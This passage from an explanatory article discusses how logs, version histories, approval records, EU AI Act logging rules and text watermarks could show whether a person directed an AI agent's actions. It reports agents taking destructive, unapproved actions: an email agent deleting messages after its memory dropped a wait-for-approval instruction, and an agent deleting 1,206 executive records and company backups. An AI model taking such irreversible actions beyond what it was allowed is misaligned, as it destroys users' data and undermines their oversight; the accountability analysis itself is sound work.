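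The stories stated exactly who had decided what, which investigators of real incidents struggle to establish. They also involved an obvious crime, and none included an operator who had written a general permission months earlier. The experiments are better evidence that such details sway people than they are evidence of how a jury would divide the blame for the backups.

### Records that would replace guesswork

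Most of the methods in the earlier sections try to reconstruct what software could have recorded at the time. The most basic safeguard is a tamper-evident log, in which the software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later removes "don't ask" from an entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. The operator could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so an outside party should regularly receive the latest fingerprint.

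The log also has to record what the model received at each step, which may differ from what a person typed. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher who told her email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. From a record of her words alone, the model would appear to have disobeyed an instruction that it may no longer have had.

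Standing instructions need a version history that shows who changed each line and when. Such a history could have settled the argument over the personality file in the MJ Rathbun case. It only works if the agent has its own account, because if the agent edits the file through the operator's login, every line will be recorded as hers.

Programmers already keep a history of changes to their code, and some coding agents add a note naming the model as co-author. Anyone can delete or forge a plain note. A digital signature is harder to fake, but it doesn't show who wanted the change, only whose key was used to approve it. Linking each change to the request behind it would give better evidence of whether a person directed it.

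Approvals tied to a named person come closest to recording human direction, provided that the person could see what she was approving. Huang notes that a record could show 47 approvals without showing where they led. In one of Huang's examples, an agent building a database for an investor deleted 1,206 records of executives, though no single step had triggered a hard stop. The finance worker would learn almost nothing from a request to approve "run storage command." She would need a description such as "Permanently delete all backups older than 90 days, saving $6,000 a month." People who see hundreds of requests may click through them without reading, so the software should request approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

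### What EU law requires, and what it costs in privacy

The EU's AI Act will make some of this recording compulsory. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for high-risk systems as a whole will start in 2027 or 2028.

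These duties would probably not cover an agent that manages a company's cloud bill, because that isn't one of the listed uses. They also don't generally require a log to name the person behind each instruction. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs if nobody notices the backups are gone until the annual audit.

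Keeping everything for longer creates a privacy problem. A full log of an office agent contains employees' messages, customers' details and whatever was in the files the agent opened. To keep the 50 transcripts in which an operator directed the deletion, the company in the 1,000-transcript example would also have to store the 950 in which no operator did. EU data protection law also prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

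A company can reduce the conflict by encrypting the contents and decrypting them only after an incident, while an outside party holds only the fingerprints. It could also keep records of approvals and of changes to standing instructions for years, but delete routine file contents after a few months. The deleted contents might, however, include the web page that led the agent to act as it did.

### Why a watermark doesn't show direction

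EU rules require providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

A statistical watermark is one way to mark text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would, with a standard deviation of 7. Unmarked text would reach 130 less than one time in 50,000.

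A watermark can be much stronger evidence than style of who worded a text. Watermarking works poorly on commands, where the model has little choice of token, and paraphrasing can remove the watermark. Even a perfect watermark in the agent's closing report wouldn't help establish whether the user ordered the deletion, because it would be equally likely to appear whether or not they did (a likelihood ratio of 1). The same is true of a perfect style detector's result.

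A watermark could help indirectly if it also carried a session number. An investigator who found the report could then use the number to find the session's log, if the company had kept it, and read what people had asked for.
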